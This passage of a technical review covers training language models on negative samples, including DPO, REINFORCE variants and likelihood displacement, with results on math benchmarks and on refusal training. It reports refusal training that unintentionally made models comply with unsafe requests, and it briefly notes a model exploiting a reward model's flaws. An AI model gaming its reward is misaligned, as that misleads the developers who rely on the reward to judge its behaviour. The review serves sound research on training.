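*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides a clearer comparison. The method pairs the model's own right and wrong solutions, then adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the right one to the DPO loss. After one round with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for DPO alone and 55.6 percent before training. Fine-tuning on the right solutions before applying DPO gave only 60.3 percent, so the likelihood term has to be applied at the same time as the negative term. Three further rounds of the combined method raised accuracy to 81.6 percent.

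### Whether anchors only cancel the negative weight

An anchor may work by returning to bad responses the weight that the negative term takes away. If so, a developer could get the same result by discarding the bad samples. The algebra partly supports this objection. When the anchor imitates the same samples that the negative term penalises, the two weights add up, and an anchor just strong enough to guarantee a bounded loss leaves the worst responses with a weight of zero. With rewards of +1 and −1, this is equivalent to discarding the bad samples. In the Countdown experiments, the best baseline Huo and colleagues found for AsymRE also gave wrong answers no weight.

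Weaker anchors leave most of the negative weight in place. Arnal's adjustment of −0.1 removed only a tenth of it on problems that the model solved half the time, and training was still more stable than with no adjustment. Accuracy also tended to rise as the baseline approached the mean from below, which suggests that wrong answers teach the model something. But lowering the baseline both reduces the negative weight on wrong answers and increases the positive weight on right ones, and Arnal's comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Multiplying the negative weights by 0.9 and leaving the positive ones unchanged would help separate them.

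The DPO results are harder to explain by cancellation, because the likelihood term applies only to the right solutions. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, one round of fine-tuning on the right solutions alone reached 65.2 percent on GSM8K, about 8 points less than training with the combined loss. Training on the wrong solutions as well therefore seems to have helped in a way that imitation alone did not, at least with DPO's shrinking weights.

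## Whether negative samples help on reasoning tasks

Mathematics and programming are the cleanest tests of negative samples because a program can check the answers, leaving little doubt about which are wrong. The simplest experiment trains one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones.

### Rewards alone and penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. The model generated eight answers at a time to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One run trained only on right answers, with a weight of +1, and the other only on wrong answers, with a weight of −1. The model generated new samples every few updates, so training stayed close to on-policy. Neither run used a KL penalty.

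They measured pass@k for values of k up to 256. Counting successes in only k attempts would be noisy, so they generated n = 256 answers per problem and counted the right ones, c. They then calculated the chance that k of these answers, picked at random, include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If exactly one of 256 sampled answers is right, pass@1 is 0.4 percent and pass@128 is 50 percent.

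| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Penalizing wrong answers, without training on any right ones, raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. Rewarding right answers alone raised it by 10.9 points but made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Even with only four attempts per problem, it solved 81.6 percent of problems, compared with 83.7 percent for the model before this training.

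At large k, penalties help mostly by avoiding this loss. At k = 256 on MATH, the penalised model only matches the untrained one. It leads by 6.6 points on AIME 2025, but that test has 30 problems, so the lead amounts to two problems.

Results on a second model, Qwen3-4B, suggest that penalties improve accuracy by steering the model back to a way of reasoning it already had. Zhu and colleagues trained the model with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, switched off. Penalties alone raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent the model reached before this training with the mode switched on. GRPO reached 93.9 percent, while rewards alone brought no improvement.

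### Why penalties preserve more variety

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how training raises or lowers each logit. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50 percent probability and two right answers 30 and 20 percent. The table shows the effect of one step of size one on a single sample.

| | Wrong answer | First right answer | Second right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
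| After rewarding the first right answer | 28.3% | 56.4% | 15.3% |
| After penalising the wrong answer | 31.8% | 42.5% | 25.6% |

The reward increases the total probability of a right answer slightly more than the penalty does, but it lowers the probability of the other right answer, while the penalty raises both. Zhu and colleagues add that a penalty barely changes the probability of tokens the model is almost certain of, which preserves grammar, and that penalties stop once the model stops making mistakes.

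This account describes single samples. The contrast disappears when the updates are averaged, because right and wrong answers then push an on-policy model in the same direction. In the example, both methods change the three logits by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10 on average.

The difference must therefore come from something that the average update does not show. Sampling noise is a likely cause. When a model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, training on rewards alone makes an update for 19 samples in 20, and each update raises the probability of the answer the model happened to write. These updates nearly cancel on average, but chance imbalances remain, and an answer that has gained probability appears more often in the next batch. Under penalties alone, only one sample in 20 causes an update. Reusing each batch for several steps and dividing each response's loss by its length could also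 contribute to the difference. Zhu and colleagues did not test these causes separately. If noise is the main cause, sampling many more answers per problem should narrow the gap.

### Keeping a small weight on right answers

On MATH, training with penalties alone scored slightly below GRPO and PPO at k = 1. To balance accuracy and variety better, Zhu and colleagues added the right answers back with a weight of +0.1 and kept the wrong ones at −1. This variant, Weighted-REINFORCE, scored 76.6 percent on MATH at k = 1 and 96.7 percent at k = 256. On AIME 2025 it scored 10.6 and 56.7 percent. After hundreds of gradient steps, performance declined noticeably under penalties alone but not under Weighted-REINFORCE.

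In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same model and training problems. They also included REINFORCE with equal weights of +1 and −1, and tested on Olympiad, a set of harder competition problems.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | Olympiad, k = 1 | Olympiad, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 96.7 | 25.0 | 74.4 |
| REINFORCE, equal weights | 74.1 | 92.3 | 35.1 | 72.5 |
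| GRPO | 76.2 | 94.7 | 37.5 | 72.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.3 | 96.6 | 36.9 | 75.1 |
| AGPO | 77.2 | 96.6 | 38.6 | 75.3 |

Including wrong answers at full weight is not enough to preserve variety. REINFORCE with equal weights on right and wrong answers lowered pass@256 on MATH almost as much as training on right answers alone did for Zhu and colleagues' model. Reducing the weight on right answers from 1 to 0.1 recovered nearly all of the drop.

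AGPO, Xu and colleagues' method, also reduces that weight, but by an amount that depends on the problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by √(σ² + 4), where σ is the group's standard deviation, and then subtracts 1 from the weight of every wrong answer. With eight answers of which one is right, the right answer gets +0.83 and each wrong one −1.12. With seven right, each right answer gets only +0.12 and the wrong one −1.83. AGPO scores about one point higher than Weighted-REINFORCE on MATH, but Xu and colleagues appear to have chosen its settings on the same tests they report.

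The results were weaker on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Every method Xu and colleagues tried reduced pass@256 below the untrained model's level, although AGPO reduced it least. On AIME 2025, where this model almost never succeeded in one attempt, all the methods stalled. The researchers attribute this to the lack of right answers to reinforce. But AGPO still penalises every answer when a whole group is wrong, so the model did have a training signal, though the penalties apparently did not lead it to right answers. Xiong and colleagues found something similar with a smaller Llama model, where reward rose most when they removed the prompts whose answers were all wrong.

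Xu and colleagues also trained a model at the retailer JD.com to label products as irrelevant, partially relevant or fully relevant to a search. GRPO raised accuracy from 78.0 to 80.2 percent but lowered pass@4 from 84.2 to 83.7 percent. AGPO raised both, to 80.5 and 85.0 percent. But with only three labels, a model can improve its pass@4 by varying its guesses more, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning.

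### The balance between right and wrong answers

Le Roux and colleagues trained on fixed, off-policy data with TOPR, which weakens the penalty on a wrong answer as the model becomes less likely to write it. Training on all solutions gave higher accuracy on GSM8K than training on correct ones alone, and most of the gain came from problems that the model otherwise solved rarely or never. They used Llama 3 8B, so the benefit of training on wrong answers is not confined to Qwen models.

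They then asked how much of the training weight should go to right answers. If a share p of the solutions is right, rewards are +1 and −1, and the baseline is b, each right solution has a weight of 1 − b and each wrong one −(1 + b). The effective share of right answers is

p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b)]

If half the solutions are right and b is 0.7, right solutions have a weight of 0.3 and wrong ones have a weight of −1.7, so the effective share of right solutions is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.85), or 15 percent.

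Le Roux and colleagues built two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10 percent correct and the other with 50 percent. They then changed the baseline to vary the effective share of positive examples from 1 to 100 percent. With both datasets, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at an effective share of about 10 to 20 percent and fell markedly above 50 percent. The best share on MATH was about the same.

Reaching this range can mean raising the baseline for one dataset and lowering it for another, depending on the fraction of solutions that are correct. An effective share of 15 percent requires a baseline of 0.7 when half the solutions are correct, but about −0.23 when a tenth are.

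Choosing which solutions to include worked slightly but consistently better than moving the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues turned this into a method called Anna Karenina sampling. It keeps the first correct solution out of 64 for each problem, then fills the rest of a 50,000-solution training set with randomly chosen incorrect ones. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so at most 15 percent of the set is correct. After several rounds of training, accuracy reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent when they sampled solutions uniformly.

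The better balance may not explain the whole gain, because keeping one right answer per problem also stops easy problems from supplying most of the right answers. On MATH, the method was less effective in the early rounds because the model still solved few problems, so discarding right answers hurt training.

### When imitating wrong answers helps

Parts of a response can be good even when its final answer is wrong. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model. One training set contained 19,000 solutions with right answers, and the other contained 19,000 with wrong answers to the same problems.

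| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Imitating wrong solutions | 41.67 | 34.00 |
| Imitating right solutions | 52.75 | 39.42 |

Imitating wrong solutions produced about three quarters of the gain on both tests. The paper is inconsistent about whether training started from the Base or the Instruct version of Qwen2.5, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two training sets.

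Yang and colleagues found that the wrong solutions often check earlier steps, correct mistakes and try alternative approaches. The weaker model could learn a lot from these habits even when the final answer was wrong, and a negative weight would have discouraged them. Whether a response is worth imitating therefore depends on how it compares with what the model would otherwise write. A baseline is meant to measure this difference, but a reward based only on the final answer can't measure it when the responses come from a much stronger model.

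An alternative is to penalise only the part of a solution that went wrong. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) had already pursued this idea and reported an eightfold gain in efficiency. Yang and colleagues describe this method as building DPO pairs in which the right and wrong solutions share their opening steps. The shared steps cancel out of the DPO loss, so training acts only on the text after the two solutions diverge.

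Yang and colleagues' own method splits each wrong solution into steps and has a language model and a separate reward model check each one. If both mark a step correct, the method halves its penalty. They applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already been trained on R1's outputs, using 66,208 of that model's solutions to 2,069 problems. Both checking models marked about 22 percent of the text in the wrong solutions as correct. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests and one programming test.

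| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.09 |
| Right solutions only | 64.64 |
| DPO | 65.83 |
| TOPR | 67.11 |
| Uniform penalty on wrong solutions, with an anchor | 67.44 |
| Half penalty on steps judged correct, with an anchor | 68.45 |

Training on correct solutions alone made this model worse, mainly on AIME 2024, where its score fell by 7.7 points. But that run used three times the learning rate of the others and batches an eighth as large, so aggressive training may have caused some of the decline. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, since they differ only in the penalty on individual steps. Reducing that penalty raised scores by one point on average, although MATH500 accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

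### Plausible wrong answers

Some wrong answers may also be more useful for training than others. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that a model gains little from obvious mistakes because it can already tell them from good reasoning. They trained a separate Qwen model to write convincing wrong solutions. They rewarded it most for well-formatted solutions that had a wrong answer but reasoning that two other models rated highly. They gave it only a small reward for a right answer and −1 for bad formatting.

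They then used DPO to further train three models that had already been trained with GRPO. The preferred responses were each model's own right answers. The rejected responses were either ordinary wrong answers, labelled by checking the final result, or the convincing wrong answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the GRPO models to imitate wrong reasoning. The table gives averages over seven tests, recalculated because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

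| Training after GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Imitating wrong reasoning | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse, while plausible wrong answers improved them by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The 2.03 percent average gain reported in the abstract doesn't follow from these scores. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's gain depends on ARC, a set of school science questions, without which its average score would fall slightly.

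The evidence that wrong labels do harm is stronger. In another experiment, Di and colleagues stopped rewarding their generator for getting the answer wrong, so some of the rejected solutions could be correct. Training the original Qwen 7B model against these solutions lowered its average score on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 27.0, while the full method raised it to 34.5.

Imitating wrong reasoning hurt these models, although it helped the untrained model in Yang and colleagues' experiment. These models had already gone through reinforcement learning, so they probably had less to gain from flawed examples.

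It is also unclear why plausible wrong answers work better. Di and colleagues found that these mostly contain wrong facts or misapplied theorems, while ordinary wrong answers more often contain faulty logic. The squeezing effect is another possible explanation, because penalising a response to which the model assigns low probability does more damage to other responses. Measuring the probability each model assigned to the two kinds of wrong answer would help decide between these explanations.

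### When penalties dominate for too long

Decugis and colleagues examined the balance over much longer runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. GRPO gives right answers a weight of 1 − p and wrong ones −p, and they divided the weight on wrong answers by a constant δ. When half the answers are right (p = 0.5) and δ = 0.5, right answers get +0.5 and wrong ones −1.

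When δ was above 1, favouring right answers, the models' entropy collapsed. The measured curves are better evidence for this than the paper's formula for the change in entropy, in which the term for unequal weights has the opposite sign. With δ below 1, the models learned quickly and kept a high entropy, but their reward and pass@100 later fell, and ordinary GRPO caught up.

To find out why, they examined how training had changed the weights of the output layer, which computes the logits. They broke the total change into independent patterns and measured how much of it the largest pattern explained. The share was about 61 percent with balanced weights and 78 to 96 percent when penalties dominated. Their explanation is that wrong programs differ from one another in many ways, so their updates largely cancel when added together, and the remaining change generally lowers the probability of tokens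 that don't belong in code. Right programs resemble one another more, so their updates accumulate.

These findings complicate Zhu and colleagues' entropy-based explanation of why penalties preserve variety. Entropy did not correlate with pass@100 in Decugis and colleagues' runs. A model can spread its probability widely without covering more correct solutions.

Their method, FADE, changes the balance between right and wrong answers during training. It starts by giving them equal total weight and emphasising hard problems. If entropy falls below a target, usually half its starting value, FADE lowers δ, which strengthens the penalties on wrong answers. When entropy is 0.4 below the target, FADE sets δ to 0.6, which multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by about 1.7. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weights.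 FADE also gave the best results across values of k on programming and AIME problems.

Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite order, with penalties alone as a possible warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. Decugis and colleagues argue that an early balanced phase prevents the changes from concentrating in one pattern too soon. The two proposals come from studies of different models and tasks, and the evidence doesn't show which order is better.

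### Why the recommended balances differ

Arnal's experiments with AsymRE, which lowers the baseline below the mean, seem to contradict Le Roux and colleagues. With the mean as the baseline, right and wrong answers always have equal total weight, so the effective share of right answers is 50 percent. Arnal's models collapsed at this point, and training was more stable with the baseline 0.1 lower, which raises the share to 55 percent when half the answers are right. Le Roux and colleagues got their best results at 10 to 20 percent. (Decugis and colleagues list Arnal's method among those that favour wrong answers, but they describe it as raising the baseline by 0.01, the reverse of the setting that proved stable.)

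The taper probably explains most of this conflict. Le Roux and colleagues' figure describes the weights at the start of training, before the taper takes effect. Suppose right answers begin with 15 percent of the weight. Once the wrong answers have become ten times less likely, which for a 200-token answer means each token is about 1.1 percent less likely, their share of the original weight has dropped from 85 to 8.5 percent, and right answers have 64 percent of what remains. A balance of 15 to 85 can therefore be brief with TOPR. AsymRE has no taper, so a wrong answer keeps its full weight for as long as it stays in the data, and the same balance can push the model away from the data permanently.

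| Study | Source of the answers | Penalty on a wrong answer as it becomes unlikely | Effective share of right answers that worked well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Nearly fresh | Applies less often, because the answer is rarely sampled | About 13 to 29 percent |
| Le Roux and colleagues | Fixed during each round | Shrinks through the taper | 10 to 20 percent |
| Arnal | Up to 250 updates old | Keeps its full weight | Above 50 percent |

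The first row is for Weighted-REINFORCE, whose share is 13 percent when the model solves 60 percent of problems and 29 percent when it solves 80 percent. Fresh sampling has a similar effect to the taper, so it makes sense that the two studies found similar balances. But their agreement may be partly a coincidence, since Zhu and colleagues tested few weights. Repeating Arnal's comparison of baselines, this time using TOPR's taper, would be a more direct test.

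Decugis and colleagues' results show that emphasizing wrong answers heavily can eventually cause problems, even with fresh samples. Weighted-REINFORCE may have avoided these problems because its training was shorter. Xu and colleagues made 20 passes over MATH, or about 140 batches of prompts, while Decugis and colleagues trained for tens of thousands of steps.

Whether negative samples help depends more on what the model can already do than on its family. Arnal et al. and Le Roux et al. disagree even though both trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 97 percent of MATH problems within 256 attempts, so when training made a wrong answer less likely, the model could usually produce a correct one instead. Llama could rarely produce a correct answer on AIME 2025. In the Countdown experiments, where the best version of AsymRE ignored wrong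 answers completely, the model had only half a billion parameters and could solve few of the puzzles.

The choice of metric explains another disagreement, about whether developers can discard wrong answers, as RAFT does. In Zhu and colleagues' first comparison, the four ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed by only 2.5 points on MATH when the model had one attempt, but by 5.7 points when it had 256. A developer who can use only one attempt gains little from penalizing wrong answers in that setting. Penalties are more useful when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works, or when later training depends on the model still finding rare solutions.

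## Whether negative samples help or harm preference and safety training

No program can check whether a reply is helpful, polite or safe, so developers instead ask people or other models to compare responses. The two responses are often equally good or equally bad, but preference training still gives the lower-ranked one a negative weight. The evidence on this kind of training is more mixed than the evidence on training for mathematics, and some of it comes from small models that are several years old.

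### Preferred responses that lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses, which can widen while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

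A short calculation shows when it happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, so the log-likelihood of the preferred response changes in proportion to

g⁺ · (g⁺ − g⁻) = ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

The preferred response loses probability whenever the overlap g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². The loss still falls in that case, because the gap changes in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative.

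When DPO makes the preferred response less likely, the fall comes from training the network's hidden state, the shared list of numbers from which it computes every token's logit. The squeezing effect alone doesn't explain it. If both responses are single tokens and each logit can change independently, a DPO step always makes the preferred token more likely. Razin and colleagues prove the same for a network whose hidden state is fixed.

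Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, and each token's logit is h times a fixed weight: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" lowers h, because the difference between their weights is 1 − 2 = −1. Lowering h by one changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

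Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They asked three small models whether they agreed with a statement, fine-tuned them briefly on one-word answers, and then trained them with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over up to ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
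|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row shows one of the largest falls, but it does no harm because the model still answers yes. The shift to the opposite meaning could also be temporary. After five steps, OLMo's probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average, but after 25 steps lower-case "no" had gained the most, at 90 points. Without the brief fine-tuning beforehand, the probability of the opposite answer rose notably only in Gemma.

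### Refusal training that made models comply

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and kept 15 percent for testing. Each model wrote two responses per prompt. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. The training did not also aim to make the models more helpful, so a tradeoff with another goal does not explain the drop. Both models refused most requests before training, and for more than 70 percent of prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a nearly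 identical one, and the probability shifted to compliant responses.

To find the pairs responsible, they developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. For each response, add up the model's hidden states at all its tokens, and call the sums H⁺ and H⁻. The score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The CHES score uses hidden states in place of the gradients in the earlier condition, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement exactly. The number of edits between the two responses, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as the cause, barely predicted displacement.

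Keeping only the 5 percent of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but when more were kept, the refusal rate fell again. Adding an imitation term to DPO also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that a modified version of DPO also reduces displacement and beats DPO on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality.

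Some of the difference between the filtered and full runs may come from the filtered run training less. It used five percent of the training pairs, about 18, so by the settings in the paper it made one update, while the full run made about 12. Other runs support the similarity explanation. Training on pairs of human-labelled responses, each with one refusal and one non-refusal, caused no displacement, although the learning rate was five times lower. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset.

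### Wrong labels

A refusal that loses a tie-break gets a negative weight even though it is a good response. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke the ties at random, so the reward model's ranking of the refusals was not the cause.

Ordinary grading errors have the same effect, and they make up a larger share of the negative samples as the model improves. Suppose a grader is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a model writes 900 safe responses and 100 unsafe ones. The grader marks 90 of the safe responses and 90 of the unsafe ones as unsafe, so half of the negative samples are actually safe. If the model writes 990 safe responses and 10 unsafe ones, about 92 percent of the negative samples are safe.

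The same grader provides much cleaner data for imitation. In the first case it accepts 810 safe responses and 10 unsafe ones, so about 1 percent of the accepted responses are unsafe. If the model is instead unsafe 90 percent of the time, about 1 percent of the negative samples are actually safe, and half of the accepted responses are unsafe. Noise is therefore an argument against negative weights mainly when the model is already fairly good, which is the usual situation in safety training.

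Long responses rarely repeat, so correct labels on other copies seldom cancel a wrong one. When a good response is mislabelled as bad, a taper such as TOPR's starts to help only after the model has made that response less likely. KTO's loss handles this case better because its weight also shrinks for responses that the model strongly favours.

Preference data may well contain such errors, since Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL found bad responses among those people had preferred. The rejected responses in those pairs may have been just as bad, or they may have been better. In Di and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training against solutions that could be correct was clearly harmful, and chat model developers have no answer key to check for this problem.

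### When a negative term helps

The strongest evidence for negative weights in preference training comes from Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They asked when a method that pushes down rejected responses beats one that only imitates preferred ones. They found that imitation is often enough if the starting model already gives the best responses high probability, but if it doesn't, a negative term helps move probability away from the responses that were likely at the start.

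They tested this with language models and an artificial reward based on length. When the reward favoured the shortest replies, which the starting model rarely wrote, DPO did much better than imitating the preferred replies. When it favoured replies of about 203 tokens, the average in the data, the two methods performed about equally. In a toy problem with ten-token responses, adding an unlikelihood penalty to imitation of the best samples improved the result for both kinds of reward, so the penalty helped even without DPO's other features.

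DPO also outperformed imitation on two real preference datasets, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral on UltraFeedback. In both cases a reward model scored the responses, which is weaker evidence than human judgement because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws, as Gemma did when trained with PMPO.

DPO made rejected responses less likely in both runs, but it made preferred responses less likely on AlpacaFarm and more likely on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, which often set a response from GPT-4 against one from the weaker GPT-3.5, and to the larger model. Their comparison changes the model and the data together, so it can't separate the two causes. Razin and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence that the pairs matter, since with the same model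 and dataset, preferred responses gained or lost probability depending on the CHES score. The average likelihood of a dataset's preferred responses can therefore rise even when training makes some of them less likely.

The theory in the two papers fits together. Tajwar and colleagues prove that a negative term makes preferred responses more likely than imitation alone would, provided that g⁺ · g⁻ is zero or negative on average throughout training. Between zero and ‖g⁺‖², a single step still makes the preferred response more likely, but by less than imitation would. Above ‖g⁺‖², displacement begins. (Another part of their result, that a negative term widens the gap at least as fast as imitation, guarantees only that some suitable dataset exists for each model.)

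Fresh samples added to the benefit. In the length experiments where the best replies were unlikely, DPO learned faster and ended with better results when its pairs came from the current model instead of a fixed dataset. It also beat reinforcement learning and imitation trained on fresh samples. But sampling from the model doesn't ensure that the two responses in a pair differ. The refusal pairs that caused serious problems came from the model being trained, and a model that nearly always refuses will keep producing such pairs.

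### What negative updates do over a whole run

Wang and colleagues call their method for separating the positive and negative parts of a loss endpoint probing. They define an endpoint loss, L_end, as the average negative log-likelihood of the final model's answers to held-out prompts. At an earlier checkpoint, a small step on any loss L lowers L_end in proportion to

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

A positive score means the step moves the model towards its eventual answers. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the positive and negative parts of a training loss have separate scores that add up to the total. If the positive part scores 0.5 and the negative part −0.2, the whole update scores 0.3. For DPO and PPO, the scores correlated almost perfectly with the measured effect of one step.

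On prompts from another dataset, the negative part of DPO first pushed against the final answers and later towards them, while the positive part did the reverse. This happened in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. On prompts like those in training, the positive part pushed towards the final answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part first acts as a regulariser, holding the model back, and later shapes how it responds to unfamiliar prompts.

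Removing either the negative part early in training or the positive part late made the model win fewer comparisons, so a negative score doesn't mean a component is harmful. The final answers are whatever the model came to write, so they aren't necessarily good either. In a run like the refusal experiment, an update could score highly by moving the model towards compliance.

On-policy training showed no such exchange. In PPO, the negative part of the gradient pushed away from the final answers slightly more strongly than the positive part pushed towards them throughout training. The combined gradient, though not small, was almost at right angles to the endpoint gradient. The pattern was similar when a Gemma 4 model was trained with GRPO to call software functions. Wang and colleagues take this opposition as a sign that negative updates keep the model exploring, though the scores alone can't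 establish that the exploration finds anything better.

They used these findings to vary the strength of negative updates during training. Their version of DPO uses the loss

2(1 − λ) · (positive part) + 2λ · (negative part)

and raises λ from 0 to 1 over the run. It starts as imitation of preferred responses, passes through ordinary DPO at λ = ½, and ends by only pushing down rejected ones. For PPO and GRPO, they keep the positive part fixed and multiply the negative part by a changing factor. One schedule weakens it at intervals, another holds it at a constant reduced or increased strength, and a third, for GRPO only, strengthens it as the model solves more prompts in every attempt.

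The adjusted methods scored higher than the originals in all the reported comparisons, averaged over three runs each. The comparisons covered chat quality for DPO and PPO, and function calling, simulated customer service and mathematics for GRPO. The gains don't support a single rule for weighting negative updates, since some schedules weaken them and others strengthen them. The chat scores are win rates that aren't corrected for length, and judges may favour longer answers. The final stage of the modified DPO gives preferred responses no weight, so it would be worth checking whether their probability falls during that stage.

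### Where the probability goes when a harmful answer is penalised

A negative weight on a harmful answer trains the model away from that answer, but not specifically toward refusing. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request with a refusal or with one of two harmful answers, A and B, each with its own free logit. The table shows the effect of a single step of size one.

| | Refusal | Answer A | Answer B |
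|---|---|---|---|
| Model that refuses half the time | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After penalising A | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| Model that seldom refuses | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After penalising A | 8% | 11% | 81% |
| After rewarding the refusal instead | 31% | 28% | 41% |

For the model that refuses half the time, penalising A works as well as rewarding the refusal, which would also give 68 percent. For the model that rarely refuses, the penalty makes a harmful answer slightly more likely overall. Negative samples are again most useful when the model's other likely responses are good. Safety training needs penalties less because a refusal is easy to write, whereas a developer may have no good response to offer on a hard mathematics problem.

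Zhang and colleagues' targeted negative training supplies the alternative one token at a time, by rescaling the original model's probabilities for the tokens that are still allowed. In their test of a 220-million-parameter model replying to online comments, it also left more of the original replies unchanged than the penalties did.

| Treatment of toxic tokens | Toxic replies | Replies identical to the original model's |
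|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 100% |
| Plain negative term | 1.8% | 2% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 20% |
| Targeted training, best at removing toxicity | 1.0% | 40% |

All the penalty methods here also trained on the acceptable tokens. Without that, the model produced only disfluent text after a few steps. On a second task, removing invented details from news summaries, a targeted version of unlikelihood had a smaller advantage over ordinary unlikelihood. Ordinary unlikelihood reduced the share of summaries with invented details from 21.3 to 3.4 percent. The targeted version reduced it to 3.7 percent and changed the summaries about as much, but it produced far fewer stray question marks, 67 against 324.

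The toxicity labels came from a classifier with an F1 score of 66 percent on test data. F1 combines the share of flagged text that is really toxic with the share of toxic text that is flagged. If those two shares were equal, about a third of the flagged text would be harmless. The same classifier also measured the results, so they exclude any toxicity that it systematically misses. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could even make similar bad words more common if nobody has flagged them. This could happen because the rescaling raises the probability of every token that is still allowed, including an insult that the classifier doesn't recognise.

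### Learning from bad text without a negative weight

Zhang and colleagues point out that their target is the original model's distribution, conditioned on the text being acceptable. A developer can also teach a model that condition directly through conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" label before each piece of text and trains the model to predict all of it by ordinary maximum likelihood. Users then receive text that the model generates after the "good" label. The model still learns from bad text, but every weight is positive and the loss stays bounded.

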